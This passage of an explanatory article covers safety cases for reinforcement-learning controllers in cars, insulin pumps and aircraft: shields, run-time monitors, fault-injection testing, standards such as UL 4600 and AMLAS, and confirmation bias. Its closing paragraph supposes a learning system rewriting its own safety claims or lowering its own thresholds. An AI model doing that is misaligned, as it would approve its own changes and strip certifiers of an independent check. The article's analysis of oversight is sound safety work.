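| Monitoring notices when another sub-claim fails | Deliberately inserted faults | A hazard that no sensor detects | Missing log entries |

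If its premises are true, the proof adds nothing to the collision rate, so the permitted rate has to cover failures of the other five sub-claims. Divided equally, it would allow each sub-claim 0.2 collisions per million hours. Supporting one of these limits with ordinary driving would take about 15 million hours without a failure, or four years for the fleet of 1,000 cars.

Tests that provoke the failure are much faster. Suppose the car needs its backup 100 times per million hours. If the backup fails at most once in 1,000 activations, it contributes at most 0.1 collisions per million hours, half its share. About 3,000 activations on a track without a failure would support that failure rate with 95% confidence. The tests count only if they resemble real emergencies, including those where the backup has to work with a dirty sensor.

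Engineers can test a monitor by secretly inserting faults. If it catches all of 300 inserted faults, they can be 95% confident that it catches at least 99% of faults of those kinds. The test doesn't measure how well it catches kinds of fault that nobody thought to insert.

The sub-claim about the backup must also cover the component that switches to it. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), which applies the Simplex design described earlier to neural controllers, requires engineers to certify this switch in advance. If the switch and the backup both get distance readings from the same radar, a single radar fault makes both fail, so engineers cannot treat their failures as independent in the safety case.

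#### Withdrawing permission to learn

When the car loses permission to learn, it stops exploring and changing its policy, but it can usually keep driving, so it is practical to set sensitive triggers. If each of the six triggers gave one false alarm per 1,000 car-days, six cars in the fleet would lose permission every day. Those cars would only lose some learning, whereas it would be intolerable if six cars a day had to stop on the motorway.

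Some failures require more than freezing the policy. If a test measures the brakes at 5 m/s² instead of 6, the shield must also raise its minimum gap at 20 m/s from 22.0 to 29.4 m, because the old gap is too short. After a shield bypass, the car should switch to its backup, because the frozen policy may be the source of the danger.

The response should also match the cause, since worn brakes affect one car but a faulty software release affects the whole fleet. A manufacturer could freeze one car after it fails a brake test, and every car of that model if several fail in the same week. Only a person should be able to restore permission, after stating which sub-claim failed and what new evidence supports it.

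#### The pump's case

*Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) gives a template that would suit the pump. Its top claim is that the controller is safe and effective. Effectiveness matters because a pump that withheld insulin would satisfy many limits and still harm the patient. The template divides the controller into a machine learning component and a control algorithm. A separate argument justifies the learning component, and the argument that the control algorithm is safe assumes that the learning component's outputs are safe.

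If the learning component keeps changing, the manufacturer has to justify any assumption about its output again after each change. A shield that tolerates any output would remove the need for such an assumption, at least for the limits the shield enforces. The manufacturer would still have to test each new policy to support the claim of effectiveness.

### A published case for a reinforcement learner

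AMLAS, a method from the University of York, builds a safety case for a machine learning component in six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) say in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that AMLAS mainly addresses supervised learning done before release. Under AMLAS, developers log every assumption about the deployed system and monitor whether those assumptions hold. Researchers have also applied the method to a reinforcement learning system that recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis. The hardest part was defining unsafe treatment.

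*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to reinforcement learning. A fixed data set no longer describes what the learner will experience, so the paper replaces it with plans for training, testing and verification. An independent team writes the verification plan, which the developers cannot see while they build the system.

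Imrie and colleagues give the example of a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach its goal on at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones and hit an obstacle on at most 10% of missions. In the developers' 1,000 trials, it reached the goal 60.2% of the time, averaged about 16 steps in unsafe zones and hit the obstacle 7.6% of the time. The verification team then ran 250 trials in which the vehicle started close to the obstacle. It reached the goal in only 57.6% of these and averaged about 23 steps in unsafe zones. Imrie and colleagues concluded that the vehicle had failed and that the developers should revise their plans.

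This is good evidence for hidden, targeted tests, but the developers' results were weaker than they looked. A vehicle with a true success rate of 59% would score 60.2% or better in more than one in five sets of 1,000 trials. The 20-step limit applied to each mission, but the trials measured only the average number of steps, which can stay under 20 even if many missions go over.

The published formulas also contain an error. State 2 is a collision and state 3 is arrival at the goal, but the formula for success requires state 2, and therefore a collision, on at least 60% of missions. The reported results suggest that the software used the right states. A certifier still has to compare the formal requirements with the English ones, because even a carefully checked proof of the wrong formula doesn't show that the system meets the intended requirement.

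None of the six stages addresses a policy that keeps learning after release. A manufacturer could repeat the stages for each new version of a periodically updated system, and Paterson and colleagues intend the deployment stage to cover updates, but they leave continuous assurance to future work.

### What the vehicle standards ask for

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, comes closest to requiring the safety case described above. It requires the manufacturer to provide a complete safety case, an independent assessment and performance indicators tied to the claims. It does not prescribe a design, so a manufacturer could argue that learning in use is safe, but would have to supply the whole argument.

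ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as when a camera works as designed but cannot distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. Engineers search for such situations before and after release, which addresses the gap that logs leave. However, the analysis applies to a specified function, and a car that changes its own driving would keep changing that function.

The scope of ISO/PAS 8800, as published by BSI, the British standards body, covers AI elements in series-production road vehicles and the safety-related properties that can support a claim of no unreasonable risk. The scope does not mention exploration or learning after release.

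### Run-time assurance in aviation

ASTM F3269, aviation's standard for Simplex designs, is meant for functions that are too complex to verify. Engineers verify only the monitor and the recovery function around them. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer, 2020) motivates this approach with the example of an autopilot that has no certification history and could cost too much to verify formally. Because the safety argument does not depend on the autopilot, the same design could in principle include one that keeps learning.

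Deciding when to switch controllers is the weak point. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, note that existing designs are too conservative and can in principle still allow violations. Both they and Lazarus and colleagues use reinforcement learning to find a better switching rule. In simulated flight, Miller and colleagues' rule kept the aircraft safe while letting the experimental controller fly more of the time than existing designs did.

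In the safety case, the argument that any policy is acceptable holds only because the shield is simple and fixed. If the shield's switching rule is also learned through reinforcement learning, the manufacturer has to verify and freeze it before release, and retraining it would require a new proof.

Aviation guidance on machine learning is more cautious than the run-time assurance standard. In its 2024 roadmap, the US Federal Aviation Administration distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and gives priority to the fixed kind. The European regulator's guidance of the same year covers models that developers train and freeze before use. Aircraft manufacturers therefore have a recognised design for containing a system that keeps learning, but no settled way to certify the learning itself.

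| Document | What it asks for | Learning in use |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | A full safety case with independent assessment | Open to argument by the manufacturer |
| ISO 21448 | A search for hazards that arise without a fault | No specific method |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Evidence on the safety of AI elements in cars | Not mentioned in its scope |
| AMLAS | A six-stage case for a trained component | Left to future work |
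| AMLAS-RL (Imrie and colleagues) | The same stages, with training and verification plans | No stage for it |
| ASTM F3269 | A verified monitor and recovery function | Possible in principle behind a fixed monitor |

### Confirmation bias

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued in a 2011 working paper that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People whose task is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The manufacturer, which usually writes the case, has already spent money on the system and wants it approved. A learning system makes this bias worse, because each week without an incident seems to confirm the original argument.

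One reply is to have outsiders review the case. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) describes competent external reviewers as a good defence, but notes that their reviews are usually occasional and mostly come near the end, when the design is expensive to change. If the controller changes every week, they would also be reviewing a policy that is about to be replaced. Their time is better spent on the shield, the model and the update process, which should change rarely.

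A certifier could also require the safety case itself to include counter-arguments. Engineers call a reason for doubt a defeater, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a log entry showing that the car got too close. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim, such as the discovery that all the brake tests used new tyres. *Assurance 2.0* also proposes a countercase, which argues that the top claim is false. Paying a separate team to write one for the car would give that team a reason to look for the second route to the accelerator.

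Published practice falls well short of this. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) reports a search of 20 years of literature that often found partial safety cases that did not mention defeaters. The search yielded six safety arguments from ten papers, including some written by the same research team. Companies may keep better cases private, but a certifier should not assume that they do.

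The last reply is to update the safety case from live data. Bragg and Habli discuss "dynamic safety cases", in which software keeps recalculating how much confidence the evidence supports. Experience in use can correct a case. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer whose deployment revealed a hazard the designers had missed: the system correctly identified cancer but marked too little of the affected tissue.

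However, live data can worsen the bias. If the software raised its confidence estimate after every trip without a crash, it would soon report high confidence in brakes that had never made a hard stop. Confidence in each sub-claim should therefore rise only after events that could have shown it to be false. For the brakes, those events are hard stops and scheduled tests.

Bragg and Habli ask whether a learning system should write its own safety case, an idea they call highly contentious. A car could reasonably add its latest braking measurement to the case and withdraw its own permission to learn. If it could also rewrite the claims or lower the thresholds, it would be approving its own changes, and the certifier would have no independent standard to judge it by.
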